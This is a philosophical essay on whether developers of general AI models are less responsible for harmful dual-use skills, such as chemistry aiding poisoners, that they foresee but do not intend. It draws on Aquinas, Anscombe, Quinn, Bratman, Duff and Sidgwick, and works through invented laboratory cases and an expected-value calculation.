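# Intended and merely foreseen effects: who answers for the dual-use skills of general AI models

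## Double effect, and skills that arrive with broad training

The doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy, holds that a person pursuing a good end may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. Catholic moral theologians developed it, and people now invoke it mostly in arguments about war and medicine. General AI models raise a similar problem. Developers train them on broad data, people use them for many tasks that nobody specified in advance, and some of their skills are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Developers often foresee both a dangerous skill and the harm that some people will do with it, which raises the question of whether they are less responsible because they aimed at neither.

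One invented case will recur throughout. A laboratory trains a general model on books, web pages and scientific papers, including chemistry papers. It expects the model to help students with coursework and drug researchers with molecules. It goes ahead even though it also expects a few of the model's many users to seek help with poisons. Nobody at the laboratory wants a poisoning, and nothing in its plans depends on one.

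### Aim, means and side effect

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas drew the distinction to reconcile his view that a private person may never intend to kill with his view that a person may fight off an attacker even if the attacker dies. In the article of the *Summa Theologiae* headed *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, he argues that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. The defender intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his intention.

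Aquinas's example is far from the laboratory case, because the person who dies in it is the attacker, whereas a poisoner's victims are bystanders. Modern writers apply the doctrine to the deaths of innocent people, but Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas thought it unlawful to cause such a death in any foreseen or foreseeable way, intended or not. Aquinas never treated the lack of a murderous aim as enough to clear someone. In his next article, on killing by chance, he holds that a man who pursues a lawful occupation is guilty of a death that results from it only if he fails to take due care.

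The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out the standard modern illustration, a pair of bomber pilots. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees that civilians will die. In "Intended as a Means", a lecture for The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett removes every other difference between them, so that each pilot expects, with the same probability, to kill ten thousand civilians. Many people still judge that the terror bomber is acting wrongly and that the tactical bomber might not be.

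The terror bomber's plan works through the civilian deaths, so they are his means, and a means counts as intended. He need not want the deaths for their own sake, and he may regret them bitterly, but an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that regret does not turn a means into a side effect. Both pilots know that civilians will die, so Bennett locates the difference between them in what moves them to act. What a person intends depends on which of his beliefs explain his conduct. This suggests asking each pilot whether he would have been less likely to fly had he believed that no civilians would die. The terror bomber answers yes and the tactical bomber answers no. Bennett calls this test only an approximation of what a person intends, but it is good enough for most cases.

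The laboratory's managers would have trained the model even if they had believed that no user would ever ask about poisons, so the poisonings are clearly a merely foreseen effect. But suppose the managers instead hoped for a few well-publicised poisonings, because these would frighten legislators into licensing rules that keep rivals out of the market. The model and the deaths would be the same, but the managers would intend the deaths as a means, as the terror bomber does.

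### The four conditions

Not aiming at the harm is only part of what the doctrine requires. Suzanne Uniacke (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, a collection that Brian Rappert and Michael Selgelid edited, lists the four traditional conditions under which a person may cause a foreseen harm of a kind that it is always wrong to intend:

1. The act itself is morally good, or at least indifferent.
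2. The agent does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act and not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

Fuller statements of double effect, such as the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, add that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Uniacke illustrates this with a driver whose brakes have failed and who swerves towards one pedestrian to avoid hitting several people. The driver must at least try to warn the pedestrian, for instance by sounding the horn. The political philosopher Michael Walzer goes further, requiring people who cause harm as a side effect to accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm down.

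The laboratory meets the first three conditions without much difficulty. Training a model on broad text is not wrong in itself, and the managers do not intend the poisonings. Nor does the benefit depend on anyone's death, because students learn chemistry and drug researchers get help directly from the model's answers. The fourth condition and the demand to avoid the harm where possible are much harder to meet.

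The fourth condition requires comparing help to very many people with grave harm to a few, neither of which the laboratory can measure before release. The doctrine offers little guidance on how to do this, beyond a rule in its fuller statements that a morally certain harm should weigh more heavily than a merely probable one. It does rule out gross disproportion. Uniacke's driver may swerve towards the pedestrian to spare several people but not to spare a dog. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones cannot defend himself by saying that he intended only to relieve the pain.

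To apply the demand to avoid the harm, we have to ask whether the laboratory could have left some texts out of the training data, refused certain requests or checked who was asking, and how much each precaution would have reduced the benefit to the students. If an easy precaution would have preserved nearly all of that benefit, a laboratory that skipped it fails the test, even though it had the same intentions as a laboratory that passes.

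Meeting all four conditions shows only that an act is permissible. Uniacke says explicitly that such an act need not be the right thing to do all things considered, let alone a duty. A laboratory could meet all four and still have good reason not to train the model.

This application of the doctrine borrows from a philosophical literature about pilots, doctors and people who defend themselves, very little of which concerns the makers of general models. AI researchers who have taken up the doctrine have often had a different purpose. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), for example, is about autonomous machines that would apply the principle to their own choices. The analogy also has an obvious gap, because the pilots' own bombs do the killing, while the laboratory's model harms nobody until a user decides to poison someone. Uniacke argues, however, that a person who foresees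 such a decision and supplies the means must still answer for the result.

### How a model gains a skill that nobody listed

The case assumes that a model can become good at chemistry without anyone setting out to teach it chemistry. Whether that is believable depends on how training gives a model its skills.

Developers build a general model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (in practice, often a fragment of a word) that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, the error for that word is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm adjusts the model's many numbers to reduce the average error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Reducing that average is the only target, so there is no separate target for chemistry, just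 as there is none for French or contract law.

A language model acquires some skill in chemistry by being trained to predict text about it. Suppose a textbook describes two compounds reacting and then names the product. A model that gives the right name a high probability has a lower error on that sentence. A pattern that captures how a whole class of compounds behaves lowers the error on many such sentences, including ones absent from the training text, whereas memorizing one sentence helps only with that sentence, so training tends to build such patterns. A developer who wanted only a good predictor of scientific prose would therefore get some skill in chemistry as well.

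Post-training, the later stages of training, shapes this predictor into a useful assistant. For recent models, it includes a lot of practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model produces a chain of intermediate steps and then an answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes chains that ended in a correct answer more likely. This practice also strengthens some skills that aren't specific to any subject, such as splitting a problem into parts, keeping track of partial results, and going back when a step leads nowhere. A model can combine these skills with chemical patterns learned in pretraining to solve chemistry problems that take several steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and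 from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

Some measurements fit this account. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) wrote 816 short-answer questions in organic chemistry, such as naming a molecule from its structure or working out a structure from laboratory readings. They tested general assistants, not chemistry tools, and gave them no outside chemistry software. Three models trained to reason, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, answered 50 to 57 per cent correctly at their highest settings. Comparable models that did not reason step by step scored 3 to 7 per cent. When asked to match up the atoms in two written descriptions of the same molecule, OpenAI's reasoning model got 52 per cent right and its non-reasoning model got none. Earlier work had found that most language models scored close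 to zero at turning written structures into standard chemical names; the reasoning models scored between 29 and 44 per cent.

This suggests, but does not prove, that the skill was a by-product. Runcie and colleagues tested finished commercial models from outside, so they could not rule out that the developers had put chemistry problems into the reasoning training. They also found that a single model generally scored better when it could use more reasoning. This shows that working through steps helps a model answer, but not what the model practised on beforehand. In the same year, Narayanan, Bou, Mitchener and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, still described it as a major question whether reasoning generalises beyond mathematics, programming and logic.

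A by-product skill can be predictable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, but the laboratory in the invented case predicts the chemistry skill while doing nothing in particular to produce it. A developer who can honestly say that nobody trained for a skill may therefore be unable to say that nobody expected it.

### The skill and the harm

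A developer might intend the skill or the harm that someone does with it. Discussions of "unintended capabilities" tend to conflate the two, but the difference matters a great deal for double effect.

Narayanan and colleagues set out to make a model skilled at chemistry. They trained it to reason through 640,730 chemistry problems across 375 tasks, from predicting whether a compound can be synthesised to predicting how it smells, and report that it outperformed human experts at designing molecules. They wanted a capable tool for science, and nothing in their project aims at poisoning anyone. A second invented laboratory might work the same way, hiring chemists to write exercises because drug companies will pay for the result. Unlike the original laboratory, it aims at chemical skill. Both laboratories expect that a few users will seek help with poisons, and both would be glad to be wrong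 about that. They are in the same position under the doctrine's second condition, because the effect it would be wrong to intend is the poisoning, which neither intends.

A laboratory can intend to give a model a dangerous skill without intending the harm that skill could cause. A third laboratory might train a model to recognise toxic compounds, and in the process to reason about how they work, so that hospitals can identify antidotes faster. It intends the dangerous skill only as a means to a medical end. It will find the fourth condition harder to meet, because the potential harm is larger and fewer people benefit.

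Some definitions of dual use attribute the bad intention to the later user. For language technology, *Thorny Roses* (2023) defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work "developed without harmful intent". The good and bad skills also often overlap almost completely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that systems which write functional code also help to create malware.

If hardly any developer aims at harm, the distinction between intending and foreseeing does little by itself to tell developers apart. It would condemn the managers who hoped for poisonings and treat nearly everyone else alike. Whether a skill was a by-product or an aim may still matter for other reasons. A laboratory that trained for chemistry on purpose can hardly say that it did not foresee the skill, and it had an obvious way to avoid producing it. These points concern foresight and the avoidance of harm,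 and they do not turn a foreseen poisoning into an intended one. Which of the three laboratories real developers resemble is an empirical question.

### Four questions in "less responsible"

Saying that a developer is "less responsible" for what it did not aim at can mean several things. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns AI systems that attack computer networks, surveys how different moral traditions would assign responsibility to the maker of a model. Some consequentialist views hold the maker partly responsible because the model has the potential for harm. Virtue ethics and the ethics of care consider whether the maker took due care, while deontological ethics considers whether it deliberately optimised the model for harmful purposes. These traditions disagree, but they also partly address different questions.

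One of those questions is whether it was permissible for the laboratory to train and release this model, given what it expected. This is for the managers to consider before they act, and it is the one that double effect addresses.

Another question is whether the laboratory is accountable, meaning that it must answer for the outcome and justify its part in it. The doctrine does not reduce this kind of responsibility. According to Uniacke, an agent who foresees a bad effect is responsible for it even when all four conditions hold. She must take it seriously when deciding what to do and account afterwards for having brought it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the contrary belief among the common misreadings of the principle. Classifying civilian deaths as side effects does not show that the people who caused them bear no moral responsibility. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and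 Moral Responsibility* (2024) holds that civilian AI developers bear some responsibility for foreseeable military uses they never wanted, and this is probably most naturally read as a claim about accountability.

A person deserves blame for the attitudes or lack of care that an act shows, so someone with a full justification can be accountable without being blameworthy. The laboratory might explain to a grieving family what it expected, what precautions it took and why it went ahead, and have nothing to apologise for. Suppose instead that the managers never thought about poisons, but by luck the model's benefits far exceeded its harms and no reasonable precaution would have helped. Releasing it may have been permissible, but the managers would still deserve criticism for not having considered the risk. Bennett thinks intention matters here, in judging people for what they have done, but he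 denies that a person deciding what to do should consult a rule about which intentions to have.

Legal liability depends on the law of a particular place and can differ from moral responsibility. A court may ask whether the developer met a professional standard of care, or whether a user's own act broke the chain of causation between the model and the injury. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to raise the user's act as a defence when the user has "jailbroken" a model, or tricked it past its safeguards. It argues that the defence should cover only sophisticated attempts, because otherwise developers could benefit from having weak safeguards.

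## The view that aiming at a harm is worse than foreseeing it

The terror bomber and the tactical bomber kill the same number of civilians, and both know they will. If only the deaths count, it makes no difference that only the terror bomber needs them to achieve his goal. Nor is an AI laboratory any less to blame for poisonings its model assists because it didn't want anyone poisoned. Defenders of double effect therefore have to explain why an agent's aim should also count.

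### Why the aim might matter

In "War and Murder", which First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* quotes at length, the Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that morality could not forbid anything absolutely without the distinction between intended and foreseen effects. Suppose a person is as responsible for everything she foresees resulting from her choices, including her refusals, as for what she does. A tyrant offers to spare ten prisoners if she kills an eleventh. If she refuses, she counts as murdering ten people, because she foresees their deaths. If she agrees, she murders one. She breaks a rule against murder either way, so the rule cannot guide her and she can only compare the totals. The rule can guide her only if the ten deaths, which are neither her end nor her means, do not count as murders she commits.

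This argument will persuade only people who think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. It is also a weaker defence of the laboratory than of the woman facing the tyrant. Anscombe clears someone who could have avoided the deaths only by doing something forbidden, whereas the laboratory could have avoided the poisonings without breaking any moral rule, by not training the model. She also accepted that, where no absolute prohibition applies, what is just often depends partly on a prudent weighing of consequences, and the laboratory's choice seems to be such a case.

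Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the view without needing absolute prohibitions. He argued that an agent who needs his victims wrongs them in a distinctive way, by presuming that they are available for his purposes. He first had to deal with Bennett's objection that the terror bomber strictly needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. The bomber's plan would have worked just as well if they then came back to life. If he intends only what his plan strictly requires, he can say that he never intended any deaths.

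Quinn's answer was to ask whether the agent intends to involve the victims, rather than whether he intends their deaths. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote his definitions in *Quinn on Double Effect*. An agent harms people by *direct agency* when he deliberately involves them in something because their involvement furthers his purpose, and the harm comes at least partly from that involvement. He harms them by *indirect agency* when he does not intend to involve them in this way, or when the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm. The terror bomber acts directly because he needs civilians underneath his bombs, even if he says he does not intend their deaths. The tactical bomber acts indirectly, since his plan would go just as well if the houses around the target were empty.

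Another of Quinn's pairs of cases concerns doctors who lack the resources to treat everyone with a deadly disease. In one version they treat the patients who are easiest to cure, and the stubborn cases go untreated. In the other they deliberately leave the stubborn cases untreated to learn how the disease develops. The same patients might die in both versions, but in the second they are useful to the doctors because they go untreated.

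Quinn explains why this is worse by appealing to consent. People have rights over their lives, their bodies and their freedom. If someone can serve a goal only by losing one of these, he should, other things being equal, serve it only voluntarily. The untreated patients in the second version can therefore complain of more than their deaths, because the doctors also conscripted them into an experiment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quinn thought that a harm brought about directly needs a greater benefit to justify it than the same harm brought about indirectly, but he did not conclude that direct agency is always wrong.

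### Victims who serve no purpose

This literature wasn't written about language models, but Quinn's definitions apply to them fairly easily. The people a poisoner kills play no part in the laboratory's plans. The laboratory doesn't know who they are, and students using its model would learn just as much chemistry if nobody were poisoned. The poisoner may serve the laboratory's purposes by paying for a subscription, but he isn't one of the people killed. On Quinn's account, the laboratory's part in the deaths is therefore indirect.

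Small changes to the case can alter this. If the laboratory has too few safety staff and assigns them to the most common dangers, knowing that this leaves a rarer one less well guarded, it resembles the doctors who treat the easiest cases. If it instead knowingly leaves a hole in its safeguards open to find out which requests end in a real poisoning, it needs victims, and it treats them much as the experimenting doctors treat their patients. A laboratory that studied only the attempts, and stopped each one before anybody was hurt, would need attackers but no victims.

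Quinn's version also gives a developer less protection when the person harmed is the user. A company might train a model to keep lonely people talking, because long conversations bring in money, while foreseeing that some of them will come to serious harm. The company does not want the harm, but it involves those people in something that furthers its purpose, and the harm comes from their involvement, so this looks like direct agency. The company might still avoid the objection, since Quinn was concerned with harms that violate a person's rights and these users may have agreed to the risk. People harmed by misuse are usually strangers to the developer, so they cannot make this kind of complaint.

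Fischer and colleagues question Quinn's view that harming someone is harder to justify when involving her is useful to us. In one of their cases, a bomb lies beside some valuable books, and we send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away. In another, we carry the bomb across the library ourselves and leave it on the table where she is working. In both cases we foresee that she will very probably die, and she does. Because she is useful to us only in the first case, Quinn has to say that the second killing is easier to justify. They find this implausible, and add that the pointlessness of her death in the second case is one reason our treatment of her seems so bad. They also argue that consent does not distinguish the cases, because Mary did not agree to the risk in either.

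I think a defender of Quinn can answer the first part of this. → 

Saving books could never justify a death, so both killings fall far short of being justified, and a difference in how much justification each needs would be hard to see. If the bomb threatened a thousand people instead, many readers might well find it worse to send Mary to her death than to move the bomb to where she happens to be. The point about consent is harder to answer. Nobody asked the poisoner's victims or the tactical bomber's victims whether they accepted the risk. At most, Quinn has identified one serious complaint that they cannot make, and they can still make the others.

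### How to tell what someone intends

We can apply Quinn's argument only once we know what the agent's plan contains. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, explains how intentions work within plans. In his version of the bombers, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Terror Bomber attacks a school, and Strategic Bomber, who corresponds to the tactical bomber, attacks a munitions plant next to a school. Bratman says he is mainly interested in the two men's psychology, not the moral principle, but his theory supplies three marks of an intention that we can look for in the laboratory.

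Someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full, while Strategic Bomber only has to work out how to wreck the plant. The laboratory's staff have to find text, computing power and ways to make the model's explanations clear, but they don't have to work out how to get someone poisoned. The managers who hoped for a few well-publicised poisonings would have to work that out.

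An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. If a colleague suggests warning the neighbourhood, Terror Bomber has to refuse because the warning would empty the school, but Strategic Bomber can agree as long as the plant will still be there. Suppose an engineer offers the laboratory a filter that blocks requests about poisons and barely affects the students' work. The laboratory can install it without conflicting with its plan, whereas the managers who wanted poisonings would have to turn it down. A laboratory might also turn it down to save money or time, but that would not show that it intended the poisonings.

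Finally, someone who intends a result adjusts their efforts to bring it about. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes course to follow them, while Strategic Bomber keeps the same course. If a year passes without a poisoning, the laboratory is relieved and changes nothing, while the managers who wanted poisonings look for a safeguard to loosen. By all three tests, the original laboratory does not intend the poisonings.

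The same marks can give a different answer about the skill. The laboratory that hired chemists to write exercises had to work out how to teach chemistry. It would reject a proposal to remove the chemistry papers from its training data, and if the model's chemistry scores fell it would commission more exercises. It intends the skill, though still not the poisonings. (Whether it intends chemical skill in general or the particular part that a poisoner needs depends on how finely we describe its aim.)

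The legal philosopher Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, offers a quicker test. An agent's action at least partly fails if an effect he intends does not occur, whereas the absence of an effect he merely foresees makes no difference to his success. Duff's example is a Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett's action would not have failed if nobody had died, because he wanted a hole in the wall, but the court still convicted him of murder.

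To apply this to a dangerous skill, suppose the finished model is excellent at everything except chemistry, where it is hopeless. The laboratory that hired chemists has failed. The original laboratory may still be happy to release the model, but only if helping drug researchers was a welcome extra. If its managers had promised investors a tool for drug discovery, the missing skill would be a partial failure, and they would have intended the model to have that skill even though nobody trained for it. A developer can therefore be counting on a skill that is a by-product of training, though none of these projects would fail if nobody were ever poisoned.

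### What an announcement can settle

A company might say that it never aimed at a particular skill. Anscombe distrusted such statements. She complained that people had abused double effect since the seventeenth century because they thought of an intention as an inner act that they could produce at will. On that view, you can make an action lawful by making "a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to be doing. A bomber could obliterate a city and make its inhabitants' deaths accidental by directing his intention suitably. Anscombe called it nonsense to pretend that you do not intend the means you take to your end.

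Her point is that people can make such speeches sincerely and still be wrong about what they intended. A company that earns its money by selling a model skilled at chemistry may sincerely say that it intended only the earnings, but it also intended the skill, because the skill is its means of earning them.

An announcement is therefore evidence of a company's aims, but it does not determine them. Better evidence would be what the company paid for, which proposals it rejected, and what it did when the model's scores on the skill went down. This matters more for a company than for a person because a company has no single mind. The person who writes the announcement may not know that another team spent six months commissioning exercises.

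### What the view grants a developer

If Quinn is right, the laboratory has not committed the wrong of making its victims serve its purposes. It therefore needs less justification than the managers who hoped for poisonings would need for the same number of deaths. But not intending the harm meets only one of the doctrine's conditions, and the laboratory must still meet the others.

Later defenders of Quinn's distinction are no more lenient. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), by Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, builds a secular version of the doctrine on direct and indirect agency. It limits its principle to cases in which the good cannot be achieved without some harm and the harm done is the least that would suffice. The principle therefore does not cover a laboratory that skipped an easy precaution.

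According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, Anscombe held that choosing to kill the innocent as a means is always murder, while doing something else that one knows is statistically certain to kill them may or may not be murder, depending on the details. A developer with a very large number of users is close to that kind of certainty. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of 50 million users independently has a one in ten million chance of poisoning someone with the model's help. The laboratory can truthfully say that any given user will almost certainly do no harm, but the chance that at least one of them poisons someone is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^50,000,000, or about 99 per cent.

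Even on this view, a developer has to answer for the harm it foresaw. Duff explains why with the example of a person who crosses a snow-covered lawn, knowing that she will leave footprints. It makes sense to ask her to justify marking the snow only if there is a reason to keep it unmarked. If there is, she has to explain why she went ahead, even though she did not cross the lawn in order to leave footprints. The deaths of strangers are always a reason against doing what leads to them. Barrett did not intend to cause death, but in Duff's phrasing he intended to explode the bomb *despite* the fact that it would do so.

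Duff is less sure about cases where an agent thinks a harm is probable but not certain. He asks whether hoping that nobody will die can reduce someone's responsibility if he is far from expecting this and does nothing to bring it about. He then considers that such a person might not have acted if he had been certain of the deaths, and leaves the question open. A developer that says it hopes nobody will misuse its model is in a better position if it has done something to prevent misuse.

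### The indifferent developer and the one that profits

Suppose that the managers of another laboratory read a forecast of the likely poisonings, feel nothing, and move on to the next item. They do not intend the deaths. They are not trying to work out how to cause them, they would not resist a free filter, and their plan would succeed if nobody died. Their intentions are no different from those of managers who lost sleep over the same forecast.

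This is an awkward result for a view that rests on respect for the victims. The indifferent managers avoid using the victims only because the victims happen to be of no use to them. Di Nucci raises a similar difficulty about the bombers in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*. The two pilots may have different beliefs about what would help to win the war, and if Strategic Bomber came to share Terror Bomber's beliefs, he might bomb the school too.

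A defender can reply that what people aim at still shapes them. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* argues that intending a death and knowingly causing one form an agent's character differently, and that malevolence cuts a person off from friendship and peaceful relations with others. Managers who need poisonings have to welcome the news of each one, and the indifferent managers do not. The book concedes that this kind of justification at some point reaches the limits of rational analysis. Its argument gives a reason to think that malevolence and indifference are different vices, but does not show that indifference is a small one.

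The indifferent managers cannot make the deaths irrelevant by ignoring them. According to Duff, whether an agent must answer for a side effect depends on whether she *should* have treated it as a reason against acting, not on whether she did. He allows that some roles narrow what a person has to consider. An examiner who fails a bad thesis can say that the student's career is not her concern, because her job is to judge the work. A developer seems to have no comparable duty to ignore what its customers do. The managers are also unlikely to have looked for precautions or weighed the deaths against the benefits, so they will probably fail the doctrine's other conditions.

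Suppose a company sells protection against intruders and also has a model that is good at finding flaws in software. When criminals use the model, sales of the protection rise. The company would have released the model anyway, and its plan would succeed without any attacks, so the extra sales do not by themselves make the attacks part of its aim. But a side effect can still be attractive to an agent. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect, Lawrence Masek, who construes intentions as narrowly as possible, distinguishes side effects that motivate an agent from those that do not.

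The company's position changes if it begins to rely on the money. If its budget assumes a certain number of attacks, a year with fewer leaves it short of revenue, and its managers have a reason to reject safeguards that would prevent too many. Once they act on that reason, the attacks are a means to that revenue, and the victims are serving the company's purposes in the way Quinn objected to.

A developer that keeps to the first position is still like Duff's gunsmith, who sells a gun to a man he knows will use it in a crime. The gunsmith wants only his profit, and he would have made the same profit if the buyer had never used the gun. Duff holds that he assists the crime intentionally, though he does not act in order to assist it. The developer knows less than the gunsmith, since it usually cannot tell which of its customers are criminals, but its interest in profit does not strengthen its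 defence.

The profit may even weaken the developer's case. Duff observes that people get no credit for good effects they merely foresaw. An employer who opens a factory in a poor town only because labour is cheap does not deserve praise for relieving unemployment. A developer interested only in revenue can probably still cite the benefits to students and drug researchers, because the fourth condition concerns how desirable the good effect is, and the students learn their chemistry whatever the managers' motives were. But the developer has to rest its case on those benefits, because its own revenue is not the kind of good that could compensate for a stranger's death.

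## The view that foreseeable harm is enough

The laboratory's defence so far depends on distinguishing what it aims at from what it merely expects. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick proposed that, for exact moral or legal discussion, we should count as intended every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He argued that people cannot evade responsibility for a bad result they foresaw by pleading that they did not want it, either for its own sake or as a means, because in choosing to act they also chose the consequences they foresaw.

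In Sidgwick's sense of the word, the tactical bomber intends the civilian deaths and the laboratory intends any poisonings it thinks probable. This does not mean that either wants them, because Sidgwick uses a separate word, *motive*, for what a person desires. A man who commits perjury to save a parent's life has a good motive but a wrong intention. A prosecutor who hates a defendant he believes guilty has a bad motive, but may still have a duty to prosecute. Sidgwick concludes that motives can make an action better or worse, but that judgments of right and wrong, strictly speaking, concern intentions.

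A defender of double effect can accept most of this, because she agrees that the tactical bomber must answer for the deaths. She claims that these deaths are easier to justify than deaths he needed to achieve his aim, and Sidgwick's reason for widening the word "intention" doesn't address that claim. His reason shows that the laboratory is accountable for the poisonings, but it does not by itself show that the laboratory must justify them as fully as if it had aimed at them.

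Sidgwick also doubted that people can choose which motive to act on when two motives prompt exactly the same action. He was not conscious of any power to make one decisive and shut out the other. Suppose the company that sells protection against intruders wants the extra sales that attacks will bring. Its managers cannot keep those sales from influencing their decision to release the model just by resolving to. But they can refuse to do anything that only the bad motive would lead them to do, such as weakening a safeguard.

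Sidgwick's proposal covers only what a person actually foresees. Managers who never thought about poisons foresaw no poisonings, so even in his wide sense of intention they intended none.

### From foreseen to foreseeable

Daniel Trusilo and David Danks discuss such managers in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*. They hold the makers of civilian AI responsible for uses in conflict that were reasonably foreseeable, whether or not the makers foresaw them. If I throw a rock at someone's head, I am still responsible for the injury even if I refuse to recognise what would probably happen. But suppose someone evil has built a machine that will kill a random person if I take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If I know nothing about the machine and happen to breathe at that rate, I have caused a death, but I am not ethically liable for it.

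Trusilo and Danks don't say exactly where "reasonably foreseeable" begins, and they think their case is clear enough without a precise line. Foundation models are general models that developers build so that other people can adapt them to new uses. Some of those uses are already military. The software company Palantir has demonstrated a battlefield assistant running on an open-source language model, and Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that the model's makers had designed it for conflict.

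This responsibility is only *prima facie*, meaning it holds unless something defeats it. Developers can reduce or perhaps remove it by taking steps against the foreseeable harm. Trusilo and Danks recommend testing what a system adds to people's abilities, for instance by comparing how college students and experienced commanders perform with it. They also want developers to hide identifying marks in the model's internal numbers and in its output, so that investigators can trace a harmful use to its source. They would also have developers monitor their systems for use in conflict and report it through a system that governments would lead.

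These steps serve different purposes. A test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result, and a hidden mark helps to identify a model after someone has misused it. The laboratory could follow all three recommendations and still do little to prevent the first poisoning. It would be better able to explain its conduct afterwards and to stop a second poisoning, but any reduction in its responsibility would depend mostly on what it did with the information.

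The philosopher John Forge, in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, also holds people responsible for what they should have foreseen, but he bases this on their role. A railway guard who fails to realise that a disabled passenger needs extra time to board is responsible if the passenger is injured as a result, though another passenger who made the same mistake would not be. Forge thinks scientists have a comparable role because their work affects people so profoundly.

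Forge then argues that scientists whose research has a known harmful use should justify it as if that use were their main aim, and cite the good use as a reason not to abandon the work. Only good uses that prevent harm count, so the laboratory could cite new medicines but probably not help with coursework. This makes his standard stricter than the fourth condition of double effect. The standard rests on his view that morality forbids harming people but only encourages us to benefit them. He also accepts that providing the means to harm is different from harming, so a strong prohibition on providing those means needs a separate argument.

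Luciano Floridi's account of distributed responsibility goes further still. As *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes it, everyone causally relevant to a bad outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. That default can be overridden, but the unlucky breather would start out fully responsible for a death he could not have expected. The paper points out that holding people responsible for what they could not have foreseen, even with appropriate diligence, makes them accountable for a time when they lacked the necessary knowledge. Limiting responsibility to foreseeable harm avoids this problem.

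Scientific bodies have adopted a similar limit. Science academies in more than 60 countries endorsed the InterAcademy Panel's 2005 statement on biosecurity. According to its text, as given in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, scientists should always consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, and a good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse.

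### Douglas's procedure and the laboratory

Even if the laboratory must answer for foreseeable poisonings, it may still be permissible to release the model. Thomas Douglas, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid's collection, examines a way of deciding such cases that has five steps:

1. Identify the possible outcomes of each course of action.
2. Combine these outcomes into possible states of the world.
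3. Estimate the value and the probability of each state.
4. For each course of action, multiply the value of every state by its probability and add up the results. The total is the expected value.
5. Choose the course of action with the highest expected value.

Douglas gives the example of a virus experiment with a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected result is a net loss of 2,500 lives. Abandoning the experiment has an expected value of zero, so the scientist should abandon it.

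The figures in the laboratory example are invented. Suppose that releasing the model gives drug researchers a 50 per cent chance of finding a treatment that saves 200 lives. Release also creates a 5 per cent chance that a user will kill 3,000 people in a mass poisoning he could not have carried out without the model. The two events are independent, neither will happen if the laboratory withholds the model, and no other effects count.

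| State of the world after release | Probability | Value in lives | Probability × value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treatment, no poisoning | 0.475 | +200 | +95 |
| Poisoning, no treatment | 0.025 | −3,000 | −75 |
| Treatment and poisoning | 0.025 | −2,800 | −70 |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | | **−50** |

Releasing the model leads to a loss of 50 lives on average, so the laboratory should withhold it. The result would be the same whether the managers dreaded a poisoning or hoped for one, because their aims don't enter into the calculation.

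A real decision would be more complicated. For example, if a rival were about to release a similar model, withholding this one would not guarantee that nobody was poisoned, and the laboratory would have to compare two options with uncertain outcomes.

### What the distinction is worth

Douglas doesn't decide whether intentions matter, but he suggests that someone who thinks they do could adapt the procedure by weighting each state of the world by whether the agent intended it, as well as by its probability. Some states contain both a treatment that the laboratory wanted and a poisoning that it didn't, so it is simpler here to apply the intention weight to the deaths instead.

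Let *w* be the weight of a merely foreseen death compared with a life saved. If *w* is 1, the death counts in full, and if *w* is 0, it doesn't count at all. The expected number of lives saved is 0.5 × 200, or 100, and the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 3,000, or 150. The expected value of release is therefore

100 − 150*w*

This is zero when *w* is two-thirds. Someone who gives a merely foreseen death three-quarters of full weight gets −12.5 and should still withhold the model, while someone who gives it half weight gets +25 and should release it.

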